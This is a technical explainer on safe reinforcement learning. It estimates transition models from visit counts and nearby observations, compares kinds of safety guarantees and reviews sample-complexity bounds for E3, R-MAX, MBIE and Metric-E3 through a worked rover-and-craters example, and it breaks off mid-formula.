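# Estimating transition models for unvisited states, and safety guarantees for reinforcement learning policies

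## Transition models, policies and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act by acting and observing the results. Some agents adjust their behaviour directly from the rewards they collect. Others build a model of how the world responds to each action and use it to plan. The usual way to build such a model is to try every action in every situation many times, which takes a lot of data and is not an option when some actions would destroy the robot. The alternative is to infer what would happen in situations the agent has not visited from what happened in similar ones. Whether such an inference can support a safety guarantee depends on what the guarantee promises, and researchers use the word "safe" for several different promises.

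### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) defines it in the usual way, by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes its state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A state-action pair, or "pair", is a state and an action available in it, written $(s,a)$. The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every pair, and the probabilities for each pair add up to 1.

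A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value from a state is the total reward the agent can expect by following it from there, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds about 0.36 to the value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 20. The value also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which for a policy without randomness reads

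$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

The transition model appears in the sum, so an error at one state-action pair affects the value of every state from which the policy can reach that pair. If the agent has the model and the table is small enough to write down, dynamic programming finds the best policy. The agent typically does not have the model, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so it must learn.

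### A rover on a grid

For example, a rover might move on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each square is a state, and the rover has four moves (north, east, south, west), so there are 400 state-action pairs. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If a move would take the rover off the grid, it stays where it is. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 06* uses the same probabilities to teach Markov decision processes. They come from a textbook grid, reproduced on another course page, *MDP*, where an agent that runs into a wall also stays where it is.

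A move can end in at most five places, the four neighbouring squares and the square where it began. The slip rule excludes some of these, since a move north never ends to the south. A rover that starts without the rule must estimate up to five probabilities for each of 400 pairs. That is up to 2,000 numbers, of which at most 1,600 are free because the probabilities for each pair must add up to 1.

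The ground is either packed soil or sand. Both start with the same slip figures, but the rover cannot detect this until it has driven on both. A few squares are craters, and if the rover falls into one, it cannot get out.

Danger depends on the rover's action as well as its square. If a crater lies directly south of the rover, driving south ends in it with probability 0.8, and driving east or west does so with probability 0.1. Driving north carries no risk, because the slips go east and west. A harmless move can also lead to danger later. Suppose a lane one square wide runs between two rows of craters. Entering the lane is harmless, but every move from inside it, including the move back out, has at least a 0.2 chance of ending in a crater. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) calls this "delayed danger" and compares it to a tightrope walker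 who has lost balance but not yet fallen.

### How wrong an estimate can be

The obvious estimate of a transition probability is a fraction: the number of times a pair led to a given square, divided by the number of times the rover tried the pair. Say it drives east from one open square twenty times and lands east fifteen times, north three times and south twice. The estimates are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, where the truth is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences,

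$$\sum_{s'} \big|\hat T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big| = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10.$$

The L1 error between the estimated and true lists of next-square probabilities is 0 when the lists agree and 2 when they have no possible next square in common. The estimated probability of any event can be off by at most half the L1 error, so if the L1 error is 0.10, the estimated chance of landing in any given group of squares is within 0.05 of the true chance.

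The rover cannot compute its own L1 error without the true list of probabilities, but it can compute an upper bound on it. This bound, called the confidence width, holds at each state-action pair except with a small stated probability, and it shrinks as the rover visits the pair more often. Without it, the estimate can be badly misleading. If the rover has a 10% chance of slipping south on each drive east, it will complete twenty drives without slipping south about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). It would then estimate the risk of slipping as zero, and if it applied that estimate to a square above a crater, it would judge the rim safe to drive along.

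Galesloot and colleagues describe how such widths define the set of all models that stay within the permitted L1 distance of the estimate at every pair. The true model belongs to this set "with probability at least $1-\delta$", where $\delta$ is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.05. The slip probabilities are fixed, so this probability refers to the randomness in the outcomes the rover observes. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the rover gathered fresh data many times and recomputed its widths, the set would contain the true model in at least 95% of the repetitions.

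It also matters whether the statement covers one pair or all of them. If each width can fail with probability 1%, up to four of 400 could be wrong on average. The simplest fix is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. With $\delta = 0.05$, if each pair's width fails with probability at most $\delta/400 = 0.000125$, all 400 widths hold together with probability at least 0.95.

Even with a perfect model, a rover still slips one time in five, so the outcome of its next drive remains uncertain. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates this kind of chance from the randomness of learning and of the models its algorithm samples. Its high-probability guarantee is about the second kind. With that probability, the average cost stays within a bound, but an individual trajectory may still exceed it. The notation can add to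 the confusion. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), $\delta$ is the chance of success, so a cautious $\delta$ is close to 1, and the probability averages over both beliefs about the terrain and what happens on it.

### Four promises called safety

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. To understand what a transition model has to supply, it helps to distinguish four kinds of safety guarantee.

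The strictest guarantee is that the agent never takes an unsafe step. Roderick and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent takes no dangerous action at any point of an arbitrarily long run. Here $\delta$ bounds the probability of failure over the whole run, which is much stronger than bounding the risk of each step. If each step carries a chance $p$ of falling into a crater, the rover survives $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$. For $p = 0.001$, that is 0.37 after a thousand steps and less than 0.0001 after ten thousand. The survival probability goes to zero as the run gets longer if the risk per step stays above some positive number. A guarantee that only caps the risk of each step at 0.001 therefore allows eventual failure to be certain, though it doesn't make it so.

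There are two ways to keep the total failure probability bounded. One is to shrink the failure probability permitted in each episode fast enough that the sum stays finite. Vignola and colleagues give such a sequence for a variant of their algorithm that draws new models as it runs: episode $n$ gets $6\delta/(\pi^2(n+1)^2)$, which adds up to exactly $\delta$ over infinitely many episodes. The other is to allow a failure probability of $\delta$ only once, for the claim that the confidence widths are right, and from then on to use only state-action pairs from which the agent can avoid danger forever with probability 1. Roderick and colleagues do this with closed sets, which are sets of pairs that the agent never has to leave. This approach forbids the rover from driving along a crater's rim even once.

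A more permissive promise is a bounded chance of failure within a fixed number of steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a requirement that the agent stay in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \text{ is safe for every } t = 0,\dots,H\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With a limit of 0.15, the rover may now take one step along the rim (risk 0.1) but not two (risk 0.19). Keeping each step's risk below 0.00005 is enough to meet a 1% limit on a 200-step drive, again by the union bound.

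When a safety guarantee tolerates some risk, it matters how often the agent takes that risk. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example where two policies share a state and a state-action pair. One policy is safe at their level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, so it is certain to end in disaster. They conclude that safety is a property of policies and cannot be defined by a list of safe states or state-action pairs. That seems right for a bounded chance of failure, but the argument doesn't apply when the tolerated risk is zero, because repeating a riskless action adds no risk. This is why Roderick and colleagues can work with sets of state-action pairs.

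The most popular safety guarantee limits expected total cost. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$, and the expected total must not exceed a budget $d$. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its form. Total cost has the same form as total reward, so an algorithm can add a multiple of one to the other and optimise the sum. The weakness of this guarantee is that it limits only the average. Suppose the rover incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it scrapes a rock or sits in a crater, with a budget of 5 per hundred-step drive. A policy that scrapes a rock on five steps of every drive and never falls into a crater meets the budget. So does a policy that never scrapes a rock but, on one drive in twenty, falls into a crater at the start and stays there for all hundred steps. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that a policy can have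 a small expected cost and still have a non-negligible probability of unsafe trajectories.

A tight enough budget for expected cost limits the chance of failure. If every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting, the chance of ever entering one is at most the expected number of such steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that chance to at most 1%. Wachi and colleagues prove this and call the result a conservative approximation. It is very conservative for craters, because a rover that falls into one halfway through a hundred-step drive adds 1 to the cost for each of the fifty remaining steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore allows such a fall only once in 5,000 drives. Counting only the moment of the fall removes the problem, since the rover can fall only once and the expected cost then equals the chance of falling. This doesn't work for harms that can recur, such as scrapes, and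 Mestres and colleagues stress that limiting expected cost and limiting the chance of failure are not equivalent in general.

Last comes the promise that a new policy will perform no worse than an existing one, which goes by the name of safe policy improvement. The agent works offline, from records that the old policy produced. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state the condition as

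$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) \ge V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_0) - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\zeta$ is a loss that the user is prepared to accept. This is a promise about reward. If the operators' present policy loses one rover in twenty, a new policy that also loses one in twenty can pass. It may even lose more, provided it earns enough on the other drives to make up for them. Galesloot and colleagues object on these grounds that the method assumes a safe baseline and puts no bound on the actual safety of the result, and they add a separate check on the probability of reaching unsafe states.

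### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

Each promise can apply to the final learned policy or to everything the agent does while learning. A promise about the final policy is enough when the rover learns in a simulator, where falls do no damage. If it learns on the planet, the promise has to cover the learning period, because the first fall would end the mission before the rover had a final policy.

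Guarantees that hold during training used to be rare for expected-cost constraints. Of the online algorithms for these constraints that Wachi and colleagues listed in 2024, only DOPE had a guarantee both during training and after convergence. The others had a guarantee only after convergence, or none. More recently, Vignola and colleagues require every policy the agent executes, from the first episode on, to meet the budget. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation throughout training, up to a margin for bias and sampling error, if the initial policy is safe. Their bound holds over $K$ policy updates with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the failure probability allowed for each update. For 95% confidence over a thousand updates, each update may fail with probability at most 0.00005, and the agent has to collect enough rollouts per update to achieve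 that.

Offline learning avoids the issue in one sense, because the agent takes no actions while it learns. But the records cover only what the old policy tried. If that policy sensibly kept away from the rims, the records contain no data on driving along them.

### The problem

A guarantee about a policy requires facts about every pair the policy may reach, including through slips, and some of those pairs are dangerous to try. To know whether a route past a crater is acceptable, the rover needs the slip probability at the rim, but twenty trials there would put it in the crater with probability 0.88. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about pairs before visiting them. Roderick and colleagues' agent gathers this information from similar pairs that are safe to try. Inferring facts about one pair from another needs a justification. Engelen and colleagues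 observe that in slippery grid worlds, a single slip probability governs many transitions. The rover's 1,600 unknown numbers may therefore reduce to one or two, which it could measure on open ground far from any crater. But the rover cannot establish by safe driving alone that the rim obeys the same rule as the open ground. It has to assume so, and Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can count as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

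## Estimating transitions by counting visits to each pair

An agent that assumes no rule shared across state-action pairs has to learn about each pair separately, by trying it. This is the oldest way to learn a transition model with a guarantee, and researchers know almost exactly how much experience it requires.

### The estimate and its confidence width

In symbols, the estimated fraction is $\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$, where $n(s,a)$ counts the agent's tries of the pair and $n(s,a,s')$ those that ended in $s'$. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the following confidence width for a pair with $n$ independent visits:

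$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^{|S|}-2) - \ln \delta]}{n}}.$$

The L1 error exceeds this width with probability at most $\delta$.

The L1 error is twice the largest error in the probability of any event, where an event is a set of next states. There are $2^{|S|}$ events, but the estimates for the empty set and the set of all states are always exact (0 and 1), which leaves $2^{|S|}-2$ to bound. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its mean), the chance of overestimating a single event's probability by $\varepsilon/2$ or more is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Underestimating an event means overestimating its complement, so bounding overestimates is enough. The union bound gives $(2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$ for all events together, and setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the width.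 The term $\ln(2^{|S|}-2)$, roughly $0.69|S|$, comes from covering every event at once, and $-\ln\delta$ comes from the required confidence. The width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

For the rover, suppose the target is a width of 0.1 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ at each pair. With 100 squares the two logarithmic terms are 69.31 and 13.82, so

$$n = \frac{2\,(69.31+13.82)}{0.1^2} \approx 16{,}626,$$

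which rounds up to 16,627 visits per pair and 6.65 million for all 400 pairs. By the union bound, all 400 widths hold together with probability at least 0.9996.

If the rover knows beforehand which five squares a move can end in, $\ln(2^{100}-2)$ becomes $\ln(2^5-2) = 3.40$. The requirement falls to 3,444 visits per pair, or 1.38 million in all. Most of the visits in the original requirement were needed to rule out jumps across the grid that no rover could make.

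Raising the confidence requires few extra visits by comparison. Lowering $\delta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ adds only 17%. If a rover uses its confidence widths while it learns, they must hold at every visit count along the way, and a bound for one fixed $n$ does not guarantee this. Strehl and Littman handle this by dividing the total failure probability by $2|S||A|m$, where $m$ is the largest number of visits the algorithm uses per pair. For a total failure probability of 0.05, this raises the rover's requirement to about 17,800 visits per pair.

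The width is also loose. With true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average L1 error after 16,627 visits is about 0.006, far below the width of 0.1. The formula is loose here because the true probabilities are unknown, so it has to hold for any probabilities. The width doesn't fall below 2, the largest possible L1 error, until the 42nd visit. After twenty drives east from one square, the formula therefore gives no guarantee about the estimate, even if the estimate is accurate.

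### E3, R-MAX and MBIE

These totals assume that the rover can try each pair as often as needed. But it has to drive to each state first, and getting there by driving at random can take a very long time. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes a chain of states where one of two actions leads to the next state and the other leads back to the start, with a reward only at the end. If the chain requires twenty correct choices in a row, an agent that picks actions at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts.

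Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, solved this with an algorithm called E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. It works as follows:

1. In a state that is not yet known, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state becomes known. (Later algorithms apply the label to single pairs.)
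3. On reaching a known state, the agent builds a model of the known states plus one extra state, which stands for everything else and which it cannot leave.
4. It makes two plans on this model, one for the highest reward within the known states and one for the highest chance of reaching the extra state within $T$ steps.
5. If the first plan is close enough to the best possible return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the second.

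Kearns and Singh prove that one of the two plans always works. The best policy's return comes partly from runs that stay among known states and partly from runs that leave them. If the first part is at least $\alpha$ below the total, the runs that leave must contribute at least $\alpha$. No run can earn more than some maximum $G$, so the best policy leaves with probability at least $\alpha/G$. If the rover can earn at most 20 on a drive and we accept a loss of 1, then either some policy that stays on known squares is within 1 of the best, or some policy reaches unknown ground on at least one drive in twenty.

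If a pair becomes known after $m$ visits, the agent can make at most $|S||A|m$ visits to unknown pairs in total, so each one is progress. For the rover with $m = 16{,}627$, this limit is the same 6.65 million. The agent may need far fewer visits, since E3 stops exploring when the known part of the model is good enough.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. In the R-MAX model, every unknown pair leads with certainty to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever, while known pairs follow the observed frequencies. The agent carries out the best plan for this model. If the plan leads to an unknown pair, the agent learns about that pair. Otherwise, the plan's value comes only from known pairs and is therefore roughly correct. The real optimum cannot be much higher, because the model overestimates the value of unknown pairs. *Reinforcement Learning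 in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) describes a version for rewards between 0 and 1 in which an unknown pair has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could achieve, until its $m$-th visit. With $\gamma = 0.95$ that value is 20.

The $m$ that the proofs require can be extremely large. Brafman and Tennenholtz's original formula requires at least $(4|S|TR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ visits, where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward and $T$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to come close to its long-run average reward. For the rover with $T = 20$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ visits to each pair. According to *Success Probability of Exploration* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2016), practitioners usually set $m$ to around 10 to 20 whatever the size of the task, which the theory does not cover. For the rover, 20 visits would not bring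 the width below 2.

Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses the data from the first visit on. The agent plans with the model that gives the highest value among those the confidence widths allow. For each pair, it moves probability equal to half the width from the worst next states to the best one. Suppose the rover estimates that driving east leads to the eastern square with probability 0.8 and to two other squares with probability 0.1 each. If the width is 0.1 and the eastern square is the most valuable, the rover plans with probability 0.85 for that square and 0.05 for the worst one. The optimism fades as the width shrinks. A simpler variant adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to the value of each pair, where $\beta$ is a constant. Roderick and colleagues point out that MBIE has a practical advantage over R-MAX because it explores only what might lie on the way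 to the goal, while R-MAX explores exhaustively. An untried pair has no frequencies to adjust, so Strehl and Littman give it the value $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in R-MAX.

Metric-E3 and RAM-Rmax keep the rest of this method but change how a pair becomes known. Metric-E3 pools data from nearby pairs, and RAM-Rmax pools data across states of the same type.

### The PAC-MDP criterion

The standard guarantee for such algorithms is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". Strehl, Li and Littman count the time steps $t$ at which the algorithm's policy, judged from the current state, is worse than the best policy by more than $\varepsilon$:

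$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the algorithm's policy at time $t$ and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this count stays below a polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The criterion does not limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are. It is even weaker for craters, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. All policies are equally good in a crater, so a rover that has fallen in makes no further mistakes under this criterion. An algorithm that drove every rover into a crater within the first minute would easily satisfy it. Brafman and Tennenholtz, whose guarantee is about average reward, consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can reach every state from every other.

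For R-MAX, Strehl, Li and Littman give an upper bound on the number of bad steps of order

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, and Strehl and Littman's bound for MBIE has the same order. Most of it follows from the argument about limited visits. An accurate model takes about $|S|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ visits to each of $|S||A|$ pairs. Each attempt to reach an unknown pair lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and may succeed with a probability of only about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, which supplies the remaining factors.

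Delayed Q-learning, which estimates the values of pairs directly without building a full model, has a bound of order $|S||A|/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$. This bound grows more slowly than R-MAX's with the number of states, but faster with $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the rover with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formulas give about $2.6 \times 10^{12}$ steps for R-MAX and $10^{13}$ for Delayed Q-learning, so Delayed Q-learning has the larger bound on a grid of this size despite its slower growth in $|S|$. Strehl, Li and Littman also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $(|S||A|/\varepsilon^2)\ln(|S|/\delta)$ steps on some problem.

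They note that R-MAX's sample complexity bound has one fewer factor of $|S|$ if each pair has only a few possible next states, as the rover's pairs do. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors when each pair has at most two possible next states.

### Why a good policy needs less data than a good model

Langford explains the two dependences on $|S|$ by the size of the table the agent has to learn. A table of transition probabilities has $|S|^2|A|$ entries, while a policy table has only $|S||A|$. But the smaller number can be enough even for an agent that plans with a model, because planning for one reward function does not use the whole transition table.

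In the Bellman equation, the estimated probabilities appear only in the sum $\sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$, which averages one function, $V$, over the next states. The agent needs a small L1 error if this average must be accurate for every possible $V$ at once. For a single function fixed in advance, with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 0.05 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ after 2,902 visits, regardless of the number of states. An L1 width of 0.1 guarantees the same 0.05 for all such functions together, but the rover needs 16,627 visits to reach it. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the L1 guarantee would require 1.39 million visits per pair, while the guarantee for a single function would still require 2,902.

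The agent computes $V$ from the same data as $\hat T$ instead of fixing it in advance, so errors in the two can depend on each other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, all earlier analyses of model-based online learning worked only when the number of samples was far above $|S|^2$. Their analysis separates the two kinds of error and needs a number of samples that grows only linearly with $|S|$. With that many samples, the policy is good even though most entries of the model may still be poor.

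The larger number applies again in reward-free exploration, where the agent explores without a reward function and must afterwards produce a near-optimal policy for any reward function that someone chooses. On some problems every algorithm needs on the order of $|S|^2|A|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps each. A reward function chosen later can give reward for landing in any set of states, so an error anywhere in a pair's list of probabilities can matter.

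The case of $M$ reward functions lies between these two. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves order $|S||A|H^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$. A thousand reward functions therefore multiply the exploration needed by about 7, whereas a full model of the rover's grid would multiply it by about 100. Rover operators who may add new hazards after exploration ends are closer to the reward-free case and should plan for that much exploration.

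### The sharpest current bounds

The number of samples needed depends on how the agent can collect them. The easiest case is a generative model, a simulator from which the learner can request any number of samples at any pair, even one that puts the rover on the rim of a crater. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the number needed at $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ up to logarithmic factors, and shows that estimating the model by counts and planning on it achieves this at every level of precision. For the rover with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives 3.2 million samples, or 8,000 per pair. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since removed the logarithmic gap, leaving only constant factors open, but calls the setting "highly idealized".

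An agent without a simulator has to travel to the pairs it wants to try. Theorists usually study this in episodes of $H$ steps and measure regret, the total value lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Every algorithm has a regret of at least order $\sqrt{|S||A|H^3K}$ on some problem once $K$ is at least $|S||A|H$. The UCBVI algorithm matched this in 2017 up to logarithmic factors, but only after about $|S|^3|A|H^3$ episodes, which is $4 \times 10^{12}$ drives for the rover with 100-step drives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed this requirement. Their algorithm matches the lower bound for every $K$, again up to logarithmic factors, and finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after order $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline. With $\varepsilon = 10$, a tenth of the rover's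 maximum total reward at 1 per step, it comes to 4 million drives. The figure is this high partly because the bound allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step of an episode, which the rover does not need.

The logarithmic factors are large. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the square root contains the fifth power of $\ln(|S||A|HK/\delta)$. For a million drives and $\delta = 0.05$, this multiplies the regret bound by about 3,900, making it larger than the total reward available. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) removed the logarithms from the bound for sufficiently large $K$ in *Closing the Log Gap*. Their bonus contains a logarithm that shrinks as visits accumulate, but the tradeoff is that the algorithm sometimes underrates a pair. Their result settles how fast regret grows with the number of drives, but not how many drives the rover needs. With the constants in their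 proof, which they expect could be much smaller, the bonus at a pair stays above the maximum reward for a whole drive until the rover has visited the pair about three billion times at the same step of the drive.

If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and the total reward per episode is at most 1, the regret bound need not depend on the episode's length. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proves regret of order $\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ plus a term of order $|S|^8|A|^3$. For the rover, the extra term is $6.4 \times 10^{17}$, and it is an open question whether it can be removed.

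*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) shows that, for every algorithm that runs without episodes, there is a problem on which it loses at least a quarter of a point per step, on average, for the first $D|S||A|/32$ steps. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. On a grid with a crater, the diameter is infinite because no policy leads out of the crater.

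### Pairs that the agent has never tried

When a pair has zero visits, its confidence width is 2, the largest possible L1 error. Every list of next-square probabilities is then compatible with the data, including one that puts the rover in a crater with certainty. Visits to other pairs do not reduce the width, because each pair has its own count, so it is still 2 after 6.6 million visits to the other 399 pairs.

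Optimistic algorithms respond to this lack of data by steering the agent toward untried pairs. R-MAX and MBIE give an untried pair the highest possible value. UCBVI, as Zamir and colleagues describe it, gives it an infinite bonus, with the resulting value capped at the most reward the agent could still collect. Suppose the rover is directly north of a crater. It has learned that three of its moves are worth 12 each, and it has never driven south. The algorithm values driving south at 20, so the rover drives south and falls in with probability 0.8. A map of the craters would not prevent this, because a rover that learns only by counting has no data on where driving south leads. Nor could the rover finish learning about this pair, because that takes thousands of visits and the chance of surviving even five is 0.0003.

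Strehl, Li and Littman let the user replace the value of 20 with any lower value that is still an upper bound on the true one. A low enough value at the rim would keep the rover away, but it would have to come from the user's knowledge of craters, not from the counts.

The rover could instead judge each untried pair by the worst model consistent with the data. It would then never try a new pair, and at the start all 400 pairs are untried. Roderick and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge no algorithm can guarantee the safety of even the first step. Some count-based methods add a trusted fallback policy that can take over. Otherwise the rover needs a safe seed, a set of pairs known to be safe before learning starts. However precisely it measures the slip probabilities inside the seed, the width at the first pair outside will still be 2.

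## Estimating transitions from nearby observations

Local inference estimates the transition probabilities of a state-action pair from observations at nearby pairs, so it can narrow the confidence width even where the rover has never been. If the ground changes gradually, driving east from one square should have much the same result as driving east from the next, and the rover can use what it observed at one to estimate the other. This also requires a bound on how much the transition probabilities of two pairs a given distance apart can differ, which the methods below take as given.

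### Bias and noise

To borrow observations, the rover has to record each outcome as a displacement (one square east, say, or no movement) rather than a destination. Driving east from two neighbouring squares leads to two sets of destinations with no square in common, so the L1 difference between the two destination distributions is 2, even though the rover moved in the same way both times. When the edge of the grid blocks a move, we let the rover record the displacement it attempted, so that edge squares are comparable with the rest.

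Suppose the rover has tried every pair 200 times, and that the displacement probabilities for the same move differ by at most 0.02 in L1 error per square of distance, counting a diagonal step as one. To estimate a pair, the rover pools the outcomes of that move from every square within a radius $r$. The error then has two parts. Noise comes from the finite number of outcomes and follows the width formula for counts, with five possible outcomes. Bias comes from using other squares, and is at most $0.02r$. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the total width is

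$$\varepsilon(r) = \sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^5-2)-\ln 10^{-6}]}{200\,(2r+1)^2}} + 0.02\,r.$$

| Radius | Squares pooled | Outcomes | Noise | Bias | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 9 | 1,800 | 0.138 | 0.02 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 25 | 5,000 | 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 49 | 9,800 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 81 | 16,200 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.126 |

The best radius is 3. Without pooling, the rover would need about 2,420 visits per pair to reach the same width, twelve times as many. The exact radius matters little because most pooled squares are closer than the radius. If we penalise each one by its actual distance, radii 3 and 4 both give a width of about 0.105. The square's position matters more. These figures hold near the middle of the grid, but a corner square has neighbours on only two sides, so its width is at least 0.163.

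If the rover has never driven east from a central square, the other 48 squares within radius 3 still give a width of 0.120, so 200 visits to the square itself would have contributed almost nothing.

A square on a crater's rim is harder to estimate because the rover can practise only on the side away from the crater. If it uses the 36 squares up to four rows north of the rim, the width for driving east along the rim is 0.149, so the estimated chance of slipping south is within 0.075 of the true value. If the estimate is 0.1, the true risk is at least 0.025, and a rover with a 1% risk limit can reject the rim without visiting it. But it cannot approve a harmless rim, because even if it never saw a slip, it could conclude only that the risk is below 7.5%. More practice reduces the noise but not the bias. Even with unlimited data from the adjacent row, the L1 error could still be 0.02, which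 corresponds to an error of one percentage point in the estimated risk.

### Metric-E3

*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) builds this idea into E3. The resulting algorithm, Metric-E3, takes three inputs: a distance between state-action pairs, a procedure called *Model* and a planner called *Plan*. The distance must be symmetric and zero from a pair to itself, but it need not obey the triangle inequality.

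*Model* must satisfy the local modelling assumption. Given $m$ observed transitions from pairs within distance $\alpha$ of $(s,a)$, it must produce a random next state from a distribution with L1 error at most $\alpha$, and a reward that is off by at most $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ is both the radius and the error bound, the user has to scale the distance so that both conditions hold. The assumption covers both bias and noise. It requires nearby pairs to have similar next-state probabilities, but the next state can be far from $s$.

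A pair is known once the agent has $m$ observations within $\alpha$ of it, even if none of them is from the pair itself. The agent never lists the known pairs, of which there may be infinitely many. It stores its past observations and checks a pair when the planner asks about it. To simulate a step from a known pair, it does the following:

1. It gives $m$ nearby observations to *Model*, which draws a next state and a reward.
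2. If at least one action in that next state is known, the simulation continues from there.
3. Otherwise the simulation moves to the extra state that E3 uses for everything unknown.

This combines many local models into one simulator of the known part of the world. As in E3, the agent uses the simulator to make two plans. The exploiting plan aims to collect reward. The exploring plan aims to reach the extra state, which is the only state that gives reward in that plan, at 1 per step.

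The agent moves at random until it reaches a state with a known action, then makes both plans for the next $T$ steps. If the exploring plan has a value above $\varepsilon$, the agent carries it out for $T$ steps and starts again. If not, it halts and outputs the exploiting plan. Kakade and colleagues prove that, if $\varepsilon > \alpha(T+1)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent halts after at most

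$$\frac{T\,m\,N(\alpha)}{\varepsilon-\alpha(T+1)}\ln\frac1\delta + m\,N(\alpha)$$

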